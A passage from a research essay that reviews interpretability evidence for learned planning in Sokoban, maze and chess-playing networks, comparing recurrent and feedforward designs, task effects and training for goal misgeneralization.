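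A simpler network shows why pruning alone wouldn't meet the 2024 definition. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an early network from the same research programme that solves mazes without loops. It marks dead ends and spreads the marks back to the junctions until only the path between two chosen points is unmarked. The write-up calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, though it can do nothing else. It never proposes a route or chooses between two. The Sokoban network uses a similar kind of elimination, but it also draws up candidate routes and makes them compete.

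The mechanism also leaves open whether the network ever compares complete solutions to a level. The inhibition acts between directions at a single square. A complete solution assigns every box to a target and puts the pushes in an order that works, and the researchers haven't shown two such solutions side by side in the activations, or a signal that ranks them. In Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, the network learned in time that an attractive push would block the way to another box, which shows that routes for different boxes do affect one another. But a conflict between two routes could change the plan without any comparison of whole solutions. The ICLR paper's abstract calls the method a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" and avoids the word "search".

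The evidence so far supports the view that the network searches for routes by extending, pruning and selecting among path segments, and that it usually fits these routes together into a solution. It is not yet known whether the network also searches among solutions.

### Larger boards

A general method for building paths should work on boards of any size. The DRC's convolutional layers accept any board, but its output layer fits only a 10×10 one. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer, which has about 800,000 parameters, with simple probes and weights totalling 135 parameters. The replacement chose the same action as the original 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

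They tried the modified agent on a public collection of puzzles, many of them larger than its training levels or with more than four boxes:

| Board | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 10 squares in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |
| Larger than 10 squares in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Within the original size | 221 of 486 | 45% |

The largest boards the agent solved had three to four times the area of its training levels. It solved them without retraining, so its path-building must be fairly general. It also failed more than half the levels of ordinary size, so size wasn't its only difficulty. Some of the sets are hard. The agent solved 87% of a set made for children but none of the 50 levels in the set called "Sokoban". The less accurate output layer probably caused some failures too.

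More thinking time rarely made much difference. On most sets of levels, the agent benefited from two to four extra steps and no more, although one level needed 128. On another level, the agent succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more.

The agent's limit is clearer on zig-zag levels, where it has to push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. These levels require few decisions but a long route. The agent solved them at every size up to 15×15 but solved none that were larger, however much thinking time it had.

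The later paper traces the failure to fading activations. On a 40×40 version of the level with the wrong turn, the path faded after 10 to 15 squares, before its two ends could meet. Training on 10×10 boards had made the kernels strong enough only for short distances. Multiplying the kernels that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve that level at 40×40, and zig-zag levels up to 25×25.

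Suppose, for illustration, that a signal keeps 80% of its strength each time it moves one square. After 15 squares, it has 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises 80% to 96%, which leaves about 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 gives 112%, so the signal grows at every square. The real network is more complicated and has limits on its activations, but it did become unstable at 1.4. On the 40×40 level, the path got stuck in a loop and couldn't back out, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step.

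Because such a small change fixes the fading, the zig-zag failures provide little evidence about whether the network searches. The network had a procedure that could solve these levels, but its weights were too weak to carry that procedure far enough.

### Two boxes, one target

In one medium training level, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to distance. It tries to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes one on, removes it to make room for the other, then removes that one and starts again, while another target stays empty. The reward for placing a box and the penalty for removing it cancel out, so the agent loses reward on every round because of the step penalties.

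Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in 1973, where a planning program works on one subgoal at a time and undoes the last one to achieve the next. The failure is rare, and the network usually resolves such conflicts between boxes. It could arise from the path mechanism because each box, considered separately, has a good route to the target, and the known competition between directions at a square doesn't check that every box has its own target. A network that reliably compared the outcomes of complete solutions would reject a plan that leaves one target permanently empty.

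The agent also sometimes chooses a different plan when the player's starting position moves by one square or an obstacle's shape changes slightly, for reasons unrelated to which solution is best. The known kernels don't explain why.

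## Does planning need a recurrent network?

The Sokoban agent builds its plan by applying the same kernels repeatedly, and it carries the unfinished plan from one move to the next. The maze agent has no memory, so it can't carry anything over. This difference might explain why researchers have found a plan in the Sokoban agent but not in the maze agent. Two groups have tested part of that idea by looking for plans in Sokoban networks without memory.

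A Sokoban player sees the whole board, so the best move depends only on its current state. Memory can therefore help only by saving work, because a network that has stored part of a route doesn't have to start again after each move. Guez and colleagues thought that a deep feedforward network should in principle be able to carry out an iterative procedure within a single move, using successive layers in place of successive ticks. But it could not keep the intermediate steps for the next move.

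By move t, a signal in a DRC(3,3) can have passed through 9t recurrent layers, whereas a signal in a feedforward network passes through the same L layers on every move. If L is well above nine, the feedforward network starts out deeper, but the DRC catches up after about L/9 moves.

### Playing without memory

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC(3,3) with several other networks on unfiltered levels. Two of these, an ordinary convolutional network and a residual network (ResNet), were feedforward. Each block in a ResNet adds its output to its input, so a later block can correct an earlier result without recomputing it.

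| Network | Memory between moves | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | grids that match the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | none | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
| LSTM(3,3) | flat lists of numbers | 5% | 74% |

The ResNet learned much more slowly than the DRC and finally failed about four times as many levels, but it still solved 96%. Memory is not enough for good play, since the flat LSTM has memory and did far worse than either feedforward network. The flat LSTM also compresses the encoded board into 200 numbers before the recurrent layers receive it, which destroys the layout.

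However, a high score on unfiltered levels is poor evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues selected the medium levels using a memory-wiped DRC(1,1), which is in effect a very shallow feedforward network, and even that network solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. Medium levels are more informative, but they may be especially hard for networks without memory because they were selected as levels that one such network failed.

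### A plan that forms in one pass

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet for the same 2 billion steps as their DRC(3,3). The ResNet has nine blocks of three convolutions each and 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the DRC. It solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, and the DRC solved 99.3%. The gap was wider on medium levels, where the ResNet solved 59.4% and the DRC 76.6%. The DRC had already passed the ResNet's final score by 500 million steps, when it solved 66.6% of medium levels.

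The researchers then trained a box-direction probe on the ResNet's activations. It reached an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the DRC, and could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The two F1 scores are not strictly comparable, because the ResNet's probe used medium levels and the DRC's used hard ones. The ResNet's probe also had more inputs, since it combined the activations of every block. This gave it 1,024 numbers per square, compared with 192 for the DRC's probe.

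Probes trained on one layer at a time did much worse. Their scores rose over the first four layers and peaked at 63.9%. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that different layers work out different parts of the plan. It is also possible that the large probe combines many weak clues that the network itself never brings together. Only editing the activations could settle this. The paper's introduction describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but the appendix on this network reports only prediction results. These results meet the first requirement for a causally represented plan but do not test the second.

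The plan decoded from the DRC gets better over the first few moves, but the plan decoded from the ResNet does not. One would expect this, because the ResNet recomputes everything at each move, so its plan can improve only when the board changes.

Bush and colleagues studied a different ResNet and did make edits. Theirs has 24 blocks of two convolutions each, with 32 channels throughout, and they trained it for 250 million steps. A probe for box directions became more accurate up to about layer 10 and then less accurate, while the probe for the agent's own path kept improving until about layer 16. This suggests that the network first determines where the boxes should go and then how the player must walk to push them there. Both groups inferred the same order for the DRC.

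The decoded routes also changed between layers in ways that look like repairs. In one level, the routes decoded from the first layer led both left-hand boxes to the same target. Only one of those boxes could reach any other target, and within ten layers the network had rerouted that box to a more distant target. Bush and colleagues show four levels, including this one, and the network had a working plan by the tenth layer in only two of them.

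Bush and colleagues then repeated their experiments with a short route and a long one on this network. The edits had to be four times as large as those in the DRC(3,3). For both the agent's path and the boxes' routes, the edits worked best at the first layer, even though the probes were more accurate at later layers. They suggest that the network forms an initial plan in the first layer and refines it in later ones, so the plan is easiest to change at the first layer.

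The edits may change the network's representation of the board rather than its plan. After one block, a signal has passed through only two convolutions, so the activations at a square mainly reflect nearby squares and can hardly encode a whole route yet. The edits work partly by adding the vector for *never* along the short route. Every wall square has the label *never* because no box ever leaves it, so in the first layer that vector may partly mean "wall". Adding it could make the later layers respond as if something blocked the short route, and the network would then find the long route itself. A probe for walls, applied just after the edit, would help distinguish a changed board representation from a changed plan.

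At later layers, edits to the agent's path succeeded more often than edits to the boxes' routes. This fits the idea that the boxes' routes are settled by then while the agent's path can still change, and it is harder to explain with imaginary walls. Bush and colleagues call their evidence on the ResNet preliminary, which seems right. The evidence makes it likely that the ResNet forms a plan without recurrence, but it is weaker than the evidence for the DRC(3,3).

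### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives independent support from a much larger feedforward network, the policy network of the strong chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine uses this network to guide a tree search, but the paper studies the network without the search. The network then chooses each move in a single pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

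The network is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own list of activations. Components called attention heads move information between squares and can connect any two squares in one layer, whereas a small convolutional filter needs a layer for every square or two of distance. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which examines the same network, reports that Leela normally receives earlier positions as well as the current one. Both studies used a version that Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned to work from the current position alone, with no loss of strength.

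Jenner and colleagues didn't expect the network to look ahead in every position, since people also judge many positions at a glance. They began with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the first move, a black pawn takes it on the second, and White's rook gives checkmate on the third.

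If the network chooses the knight move because of the mate, its choice should depend on information about the square where the rook will land. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both positions and copied the activations at one square from the altered position into the original. This is the same kind of experiment as copying the cheese channels from one maze into another.

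At layer 10, replacing the activations at the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing them at the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, or from 50% to about 37%. This comparison excludes the landing square of the first move and the square where the position had been altered.

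They also found one route this information takes to the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together did much less damage. A simple probe also predicted the best third move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

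The result depends on the choice of puzzles. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, so some of these components may be specific to sacrifices. Copying the activations also makes the right move less likely by removing information the network needs, whereas the best edits in Sokoban gave the agent a different line of play to follow. Leela also learned from a planner, because AlphaZero-style training teaches the network to predict the moves that a tree search selects, while the Sokoban agents learned from reward alone.

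Even so, the network computes its first move partly from a move it would make later, all in one forward pass, which is more than a heuristic does. Whether this amounts to a plan depends on how much of the line of play the network represents. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the squares of the opponent's reply, perhaps because the reply is usually obvious.

### A test that requires memory

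None of these feedforward networks could do better with extra thinking steps, the ability that first drew attention to the DRC. Each thinking step shows the network the same picture again, and because a feedforward network stores no state between steps, it computes the same probabilities each time.

Walking in circles wouldn't help a feedforward network either, because when the player returns to its starting square, the picture and the action probabilities are the same as before. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that their ResNet therefore cannot show the pacing they observed in the DRC. The maze agent is also feedforward, so it doesn't gain extra time to plan by moving back and forth.

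So the lack of a thinking-time result for the maze agent is no evidence that it doesn't plan. The test requires a network that can store its work between steps, and the maze agent would fail it even if it computed a perfect route at every step. Guez and colleagues' three signs of planning are a poor fit for networks without this memory, because such networks can't show one of the signs.

The nearest substitute is to follow the computation from layer to layer, as both groups did with the Sokoban ResNets. A probe for the next move will usually improve with depth whether or not the network plans, because later layers are closer to the output. Improvement is better evidence of planning when the probe predicts moves that are still far off. For the maze agent, researchers could train a probe on each layer to predict turns at distant forks.

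### More ticks or more layers?

Recurrent networks also differ in how much they use depth and how much they use repetition. Before each move, a DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once, a DRC(3,3) runs three layers three times, and a DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times. All three do nine layers of sequential computation per move, but the DRC(1,9) uses the same weights every time.

Guez and colleagues found that repetition without stacking was less effective. The DRC(9,1) learned slowly at first but later roughly matched the DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels. After a billion steps of training on medium levels, the DRC(9,1) scored 94% and the DRC(3,3) scored 91.5%.

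Bush and colleagues trained one network of each extreme design for 100 million steps. The DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen unfiltered levels and the DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%. Five thinking steps let the DRC(9,1) solve a further 5.3% of medium levels, and the DRC(1,9) a further 0.8%. Both networks received 45 extra layers of computation, but the one with more ticks gained less, so the number of ticks can't determine the gain.

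The 0.8% may not be a real gain, since it amounts to only eight levels if Bush and colleagues used 1,000, as they did for the DRC(3,3). Yet probes could decode a plan from the DRC(1,9), the plan improved over the extra ticks, and edits to it steered both the agent and the boxes more often than random vectors did. A better plan evidently doesn't always lead to more solved levels. The network may have lacked the capacity to turn its plan into good play, or the plan may have improved mostly on levels it would have solved anyway.

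Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, did benefit from thinking steps, by about as much as their DRC(3,3). According to Guez and colleagues, a DRC(1,1) has the same number of parameters as a DRC(1,9). The most obvious difference is that the DRC(1,9) runs nine ticks before its first move. Perhaps a single layer gains little from further ticks after those nine. This is only a guess, because the two networks come from different groups and one trained for twenty times as long as the other.

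The DRC(1,1) also shows that the thinking-step test is a poor measure of skill. Its plan improves with time, and thinking steps remove about 60% of its early pacing, compared with 75% for the DRC(3,3). Researchers associate this behaviour with planning, yet the DRC(1,1) solves fewer medium levels than the ResNet, which shows none of it. On medium levels, the box-direction probe reached 72.3% for the DRC(1,1) and 84.5% for the ResNet, though the ResNet's probe used many more activations. The DRC(1,1) predicts nearby box moves well but distant ones badly.

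Unlike ticks, stacked layers can specialise. In the DRC(9,1), probes could reliably read box directions only in layers 6 to 8, and the agent's directions only in layers 8 and 9. Edits to a box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, though the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the boxes' routes but only layer 6 can change them, and that the last layers turn the routes into steps for the player. But the DRC(9,1) took more moves to form a plan than the other two designs, presumably because each of its layers runs only once per move.

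In Sokoban, a network can form something like a plan whether it has many ticks and one layer, one tick and many layers, or no memory at all. The three designs differ in how quickly the plan forms, how far ahead it reaches and how much it helps.

### Recurrent networks that learn from solved mazes

If planning depended mainly on recurrence, recurrent networks should do well on mazes, and researchers have studied this. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues trained recurrent networks to learn algorithms through supervision, showing them correct solutions instead of giving them rewards. The hope is that a network trained on small problems will learn a step it can repeat more times to solve larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues note that researchers have taken success on problems far beyond those in training as a sign of algorithmic reasoning.

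They also cite Knutson and colleagues, who studied maze-solving networks of this kind in 2024 and argue that the networks do not generalize or implement correct algorithms.

Recurrence lets a network repeat a step as often as a maze requires, but it doesn't ensure that the step is correct. A network could do well on many mazes without a correct algorithm. For example, filling in dead ends works in mazes of any size as long as they have no loops. It can fail in a maze with a loop, because a closed loop has no dead end from which to start filling. If every training maze is free of loops, testing the network on bigger mazes of the same type won't reveal the problem.

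These networks are also limited evidence about the maze agent, even though they solve mazes. A network that learns from solved mazes represents a whole route because it is trained to output one. The maze agent only has to output the next move, and it is unclear whether reward for reaching the cheese trains it to work out the rest of the route.

### A coarser grid and fewer layers

The two agents' networks differ in more than memory. All the Sokoban networks with readable plans keep one grid position for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues' ResNet does no down-sampling. The one that Guez and colleagues trained reduces an 80×80 picture only to 10×10, which is one position per square.

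The maze agent represents a 25×25 maze on a 16×16 grid, so one step of the mouse is a shift of only 0.64 of a grid position. The kernels that extend paths in the DRC work because a shift of one position always means one push. In the maze agent, a shift of one position would mean about one and a half steps, and a corridor can share a position with the wall beside it. The network could use several channels to record where the corridor lies within a position, but it would have to learn a more complicated rule than the DRC did.

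A network can still navigate well with a coarse grid. Guez and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) to cross a 32×32 board with obstacles, using an encoder that reduces the board to 16×16, and it reached the goal in 99% of levels. But the obstacles were blocks at least two squares wide, which a 16×16 grid can represent much more easily than thin maze walls. They measured only success on this task, so we don't know whether the network had a plan.

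The maze agent is also shallower, with 15 convolutional layers, while the two Sokoban ResNets in which researchers looked for plans have 27 and 48. In a winding maze, a route to the cheese may take 50 steps or more. If the maze agent traced such a route one position per layer, it would run out of layers well before the end, even with the help of a coarser grid. It might still trace short routes this way and rely on cues for long ones. That would fit the finding that the mouse is less likely to go for the cheese when the route is longer, though a network that used only cues could produce the same pattern.

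Training new networks on the same mazes could separate these explanations. A deep ResNet with one position per square would remove the differences in depth and resolution but still have no memory. If probes could predict its later turns at distant forks from its activations, and editing those activations changed its route, the maze agent's coarse grid or small number of layers would be the likelier obstacle. If the probes found nothing, and a DRC trained on those mazes had no plan either, the mazes themselves would probably explain the lack of planning.

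## Does the task decide whether an agent learns to plan?

A wrong turn in a maze delays the mouse, but a bad push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues expected extra thinking time to matter most in games with irreversible mistakes. If they are right, the two agents may differ more because of their games than because of their networks. The cleanest test would be to train one network design on both games and look for a plan in each trained network. The studies of these two agents didn't do that, but several experiments change the task while keeping the network roughly the same, and the rules of the games already suggest what to expect.

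### What each game rewards

The training settings further widen the gap in how much reward the two agents lose by making mistakes. Langosco and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step in the maze, whereas the Sokoban agents trained with a factor of 0.97. Suppose a player needs 30 moves and wastes another 20. In the maze, the detour lowers the discounted value of the cheese from about 9.7 to 9.5. In Sokoban, it lowers the value of finishing the level from about 4.0 to 2.2, and each extra step also carries a penalty. So the maze agent had a strong incentive to reach the cheese eventually but only a weak one to go straight there.

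Sokoban also has far more possible situations. On an open 8×8 board with the cheese in a fixed place, only the mouse's position changes, so one arrow for each of the 64 squares would cover every case. A player and four boxes can be arranged on the same board in about 38 million ways. The right move from a square then depends on where the boxes are, and a good route for one box may block another. Walls reduce both numbers, but the gap remains very large. This gap would probably make fixed rules less useful and favour a network that works out new routes for each level.

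The number of possible routes matters too. A Procgen maze has a single direct route to the cheese, while a Sokoban level often has several solutions. The mouse must find its route but never has to choose between routes to the same place, so it has less use for the competition between routes that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes in the DRC.

The reward an agent loses with each extra step should affect how long it spends thinking. In Sokoban, ten wasted moves reduce the value of all later rewards by about 26%, before counting any penalties. In the maze they reduce it by 1%, and the mouse has an action for staying put. A maze agent with memory could therefore stand still and think while losing almost no reward.

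The limited evidence suggests that the exact size of the step penalty is not critical. Taufeeque and colleagues used a penalty ten times as large as Guez and colleagues did, yet thinking steps improved both groups' networks by about 5 percentage points on medium levels. The networks that Taufeeque and colleagues retrained with a smaller penalty for waiting still solved between about 60% and 70% of medium levels. But both groups used the same discount factor, which accounts for much of the penalty for delay, so neither comparison shows what happens when thinking is barely penalized.

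### Could an agent solve mazes without a plan?

The maze is more forgiving than Sokoban, but it may still require planning. At a fork, an agent often can't tell from the nearby walls which branch leads to the cheese, because moving one distant wall can change which branch is correct. If a route passes ten forks with two branches each, guessing gets them all right once in 1,024 attempts on average. An agent that reliably takes the direct route must somehow use information about distant parts of the maze.

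The mouse could also reach the cheese without taking the direct route. A maze without loops that has 100 open squares has 99 links between neighbouring squares. A mouse that always follows the wall on its left passes along each link at most twice, so it finds the cheese within 198 steps. It can follow this rule without representing later moves. With a discount factor of 0.999, it earns at least 8.2 of the 10 points, compared with 9.7 for a direct route of 30 steps. With Sokoban's factor of 0.97, a 198-step route would earn about 0.02 and the direct route 4.0. The same maze can therefore give an agent a weak or a strong reason to find the direct route, depending on the discount factor.

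The maze agent has no memory, so it can't remember which way it was going, as following a wall requires. It also can't keep track of the branches it has tried. When it returns to a fork from a dead end, it sees nearly the same picture as before and is about as likely to take the same branch again. It has to work out the right turn from the picture or rely on chance. In mazes, a lack of memory could therefore make it more useful to compute the route in advance, while a recurrent network might do well enough by following walls.

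An agent can compute the route through a maze without doing much of what the DRC does in Sokoban. A network that filled in dead ends would never have to compare complete routes, though the squares left over would closely resemble a plan. Probes are needed to find out whether the maze agent does this, because it can't be inferred from the rules of the game.

### One network on medium and hard levels

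Taufeeque and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison by testing the DRC(3,3) on two grades of Sokoban level. At successive points in training, they measured how many more levels it solved with eight thinking steps than with none. The same weights played both grades, so any difference in this gain between the grades must come from the levels.

On both medium and hard levels, most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After about 200 million steps, the gain held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, which made it less short-sighted without outside help.

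The gain may have shrunk simply because the agent also became much better at medium levels without extra time, leaving fewer failures for thinking steps to correct. At the end of training, six thinking steps still let the agent solve about three in ten of the medium levels it would otherwise have failed. The shrinking gain is poor evidence that the network came to plan less, because the network could have planned just as much and finished more of the work in time.

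The agent also seems to need more thinking time on levels with longer solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by how many thinking steps the agent needed to first solve them, and the groups that needed more steps had longer optimal solutions on average. This fits a network that builds routes square by square. But these were test levels, and the network was trained only on the unfiltered set, so the result can reveal an ability without showing that harder levels caused it.

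Guez and colleagues found that the variety of training levels matters as well as their difficulty. Networks trained on 1,000 levels instead of 900,000 solved a smaller share even of the levels they had trained on. They attribute this to exploration, because a large set contains easy levels that an untrained agent can solve by luck, and those successes prepare it for harder ones. So even in a game that strongly rewards planning, an agent can fail to learn to plan if it never solves a level.

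In Sokoban, searching more than these networks do also solves more levels. On the hard set, Guez and colleagues' DRC(9,1) solved 80% of levels in under 48 minutes of computing. A tree search guided by a small DRC(1,1) solved 94%, but took 10 hours. Mazes are not hard in this way, because a standard algorithm finds the shortest route after visiting each square once.

### The same designs in other games

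Guez and colleagues tested their DRC in several other games, of which Gridworld is the most useful for this comparison. In Gridworld, which has a 32×32 board, stepping on an obstacle ends the episode with a penalty. An agent can avoid that mistake by looking one square ahead, so the task is mostly to find a route, as in the maze.

They compared the DRC in both Gridworld and Sokoban with an ordinary convolutional network and with a *value iteration network*, or VIN. A VIN has a classical planning method built into its structure. In its simplest form, the method gives every square x a value V and updates it repeatedly from the squares around it:

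V(x) ← maxₐ [R(x) + γ V(xₐ)]

Here R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and xₐ is the square that move a leads to. After enough updates, the agent only has to move to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

| Game | Training steps | DRC(3,3) | Ordinary convolutional network | VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 1 million | 30% | 3% | 80% |
| Gridworld | 10 million | 99% | 90% | 97% |
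| Sokoban, unfiltered | 20 million | 80% | 25% | 12% |
| Sokoban, unfiltered | 1 billion | 99% | 92% | 56% |

The VIN learned Gridworld fastest, with about 20,000 parameters against more than 4 million for each of the other two networks, but it finished last in Sokoban. This result would be expected if the main difficulty of Sokoban lies in the boxes. A value for each square is enough to guide a player who only has to walk, but in Sokoban a square has no single value, because its value depends on where the four boxes are. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the VIN, because it received the player's position directly in Gridworld and had to learn to find it in Sokoban. Still, the large reversal shows that skill at finding routes does not automatically carry over to Sokoban.

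The DRC's advantage is less closely tied to irreversibility. In Boxworld, a player collects coloured keys and opens matching boxes until it reaches a goal. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can make the level impossible. After 200 million steps the DRC solved about 80% of levels and the best ResNet about 50%, but several methods eventually became nearly perfect. Networks without memory can therefore learn a game with permanent mistakes, though the DRC learned it faster. The solutions were at most four boxes long, which may have helped the other networks catch up.

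The DRC also learned faster and scored higher than the ResNets in Mini PacMan, where the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. But the DRC had about twice as many parameters as the ResNet, so its structure may not fully explain these results. On five Atari games that the researchers chose because they seemed to require planning, the DRC(3,3) did much better than flat LSTMs on two and about as well on the other three. Guez and colleagues conclude that more research is needed to understand when the DRC's design helps in Atari.

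High scores in these games do not show that the networks planned. Guez and colleagues reported the effect of thinking steps only for Sokoban. The same test would be easy to run in Gridworld or Boxworld, where nothing moves while the player waits. In Mini PacMan, researchers would also have to freeze the ghosts.

Bush and colleagues report evidence from inside the network that a DRC also plans in Mini PacMan. That game has no boxes to push, so planning in a DRC would not depend on Sokoban's particular puzzle. But a plan there can't look quite like a Sokoban plan. In Guez and colleagues' version, each ghost moves with probability 0.95 at every step, so the chance that a given ghost moves on all of the next ten steps is only about 60%. The food also returns once the player has eaten it all, and the game continues. It is therefore hard to settle in advance which direction the player will next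 enter a distant square from, whenever that happens, and a useful plan would cover fewer steps and change more often. The Sokoban probes, if applied to this game unchanged, could score poorly on a network that planned well.

Bush and colleagues say it remains unanswered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They name the network's architecture and the environment's dynamics as factors for future work.

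### Training levels that leave the goal open

A task can require careful planning without making clear what the plan should achieve. In Langosco and colleagues' original maze experiment, the cheese was always in the corner. The levels in the Sokoban studies put targets in different places, so an agent that always pushed boxes to the same part of the board would have earned little.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines how often training levels must separate two goals before an agent learns the right one. It calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the mistaken goal perfectly and still do badly by the true one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the mistaken goal by always heading for the corner loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so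 its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, it may stop at this one when α ≤ ε.

The argument shows only that the failure is possible. It applies to every policy, however it chooses its moves. Skill at planning does not protect against the failure, because a perfect route planner that always headed for the corner would have the same small average loss.

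The researchers tested three games, each with its own mistaken goal:

| Game | Mistaken goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training became reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the top-left corner | Go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys that open chests | Collect more keys than needed | about 10% |

In the corner maze, the agent would still learn to go to the corner even if the reward contradicted that mistaken goal on one level in a hundred. The third game requires more foresight, because the mouse needs a key for each chest and the order in which it collects things affects its return. The researchers' solver compares 21,600 sequences per level to find the best possible return. Yet the greater need for planning evidently did not make the intended goal easier to learn, since ordinary training needed about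 as many levels that distinguished it from the mistaken goal as in the corner maze.

The reason the dish maze needed fewer is uncertain. In that game, the episode ends when the mouse touches the dish, so a mouse that goes to the dish first loses the whole reward. In the other game, a mouse that goes to the corner first can still reach the cheese. The irreversible mistake may have provided a clearer training signal, but the games also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

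In the main experiments, six channels of the input showed the position of the dish and only one showed the cheese. With one channel for each, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Which goal an agent learns therefore depends on how the input presents the two objects as well as on how often levels distinguish between them. Longer training helped a little. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, the agent gradually stopped making the mistake after 200 million steps, but with rarer ones even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

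The method the paper recommends is to train on levels where the agent's *regret* is high. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = maxπ′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level and V is the expected return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method replays those levels more often. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. The most capable version, which also edits levels and uses the exact best possible return, remained robust at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

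All these networks were feedforward, because the researchers replaced the LSTM in a standard design with an ordinary layer, as Langosco and colleagues had done. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show whether a network with memory would need more or fewer distinguishing levels. It also doesn't apply directly to the maze agent. These mazes have walls on a random quarter of their squares, so they can contain loops and open areas, and the cheese in a distinguishing level can be anywhere.

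The maze agent's training levels show why the position matters. With a 5×5 cheese region, the cheese was usually away from the exact corner square but always in the top-right region. Most levels therefore distinguished the goal of reaching the cheese from the mistaken goal of reaching the corner square, but none distinguished it from the mistaken goal of reaching the region.

Training levels that are consistent with more than one goal may also affect how an agent finds its way. When the cheese is always towards the upper right, a tendency to go up and right helps in nearly every maze. That tendency would not help on average if the cheese could be anywhere, so the network would have to rely more on the positions of the cheese and the walls. The placement of the cheese could therefore have made the maze agent both more likely to head for the corner and less dependent on working out routes.

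### Combinations still to test

In most of this work, agents trained on different tasks also had different networks. The table shows what the studies discussed here tested for each combination of network and task. "Scores" means that they measured only success rates or game scores, and a dash means that none of them tested the combination.

| Network | Maze, cheese kept in one region | Maze or open grid, goal anywhere | Sokoban, targets anywhere | Sokoban, targets kept in one region | Mini PacMan |
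|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Behaviour and steering edits, no plan probes | Scores | Plan probes and preliminary edits | – | Scores |
| DRC | – | Scores | Plan probes, edits, thinking steps and analysis of weights | – | Scores and evidence of planning |
| Flat LSTM | – | – | Scores and thinking steps | – | – |

The easiest missing experiment is to train plan probes on the existing maze agent to predict which way it will turn at forks it has not yet reached. The open mazes from the minimax regret paper would make a good second test. When two routes are equally short, the walls don't determine which one the mouse will take. If a small probe could predict the choice several steps ahead from a network's activations, but not from the picture, that would be better evidence of a plan than predicting the only available path.

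Training a DRC on mazes with the cheese in the corner would show what memory adds when the goal is ambiguous. Researchers would also need to train a second DRC with the cheese placed anywhere, since otherwise the fixed location could explain the lack of a plan. They should train each network once with a discount factor of 0.999 and once with 0.97. At 0.999, a DRC might just learn to follow walls, which would make it look as if mazes never lead to planning. If a plan appeared only at 0.97, the greater penalty for delay would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also give these networks thinking steps and compare the gains directly with those in Sokoban.

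The reverse experiment would train a Sokoban agent on levels whose targets always lie in one region, then test it on levels with targets elsewhere. If the four targets can be anywhere in the top-right quarter during training, the agent still has to look for them to place a box exactly, just as the maze agent had to notice cheese in its 5×5 region. But if they are on the same four squares in every training level, the agent could ignore what they look like.

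A DRC might not learn location as the mistaken goal from this kind of training, for a reason unrelated to planning. Its convolutional layers apply the same weights at every square, which makes it easier to respond to what a target looks like than to where it is. Guez and colleagues added an input that marks the edge of the board to help the network locate it. The DRC would therefore be more likely to learn location as the mistaken goal if the targets were beside a corner than if they were in the middle. If it still didn't, training a ResNet on the same levels would help to show whether the cause was the DRC's recurrence or its convolutional layers, which the ResNet also has.

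## Does having a plan make an agent goal-directed?

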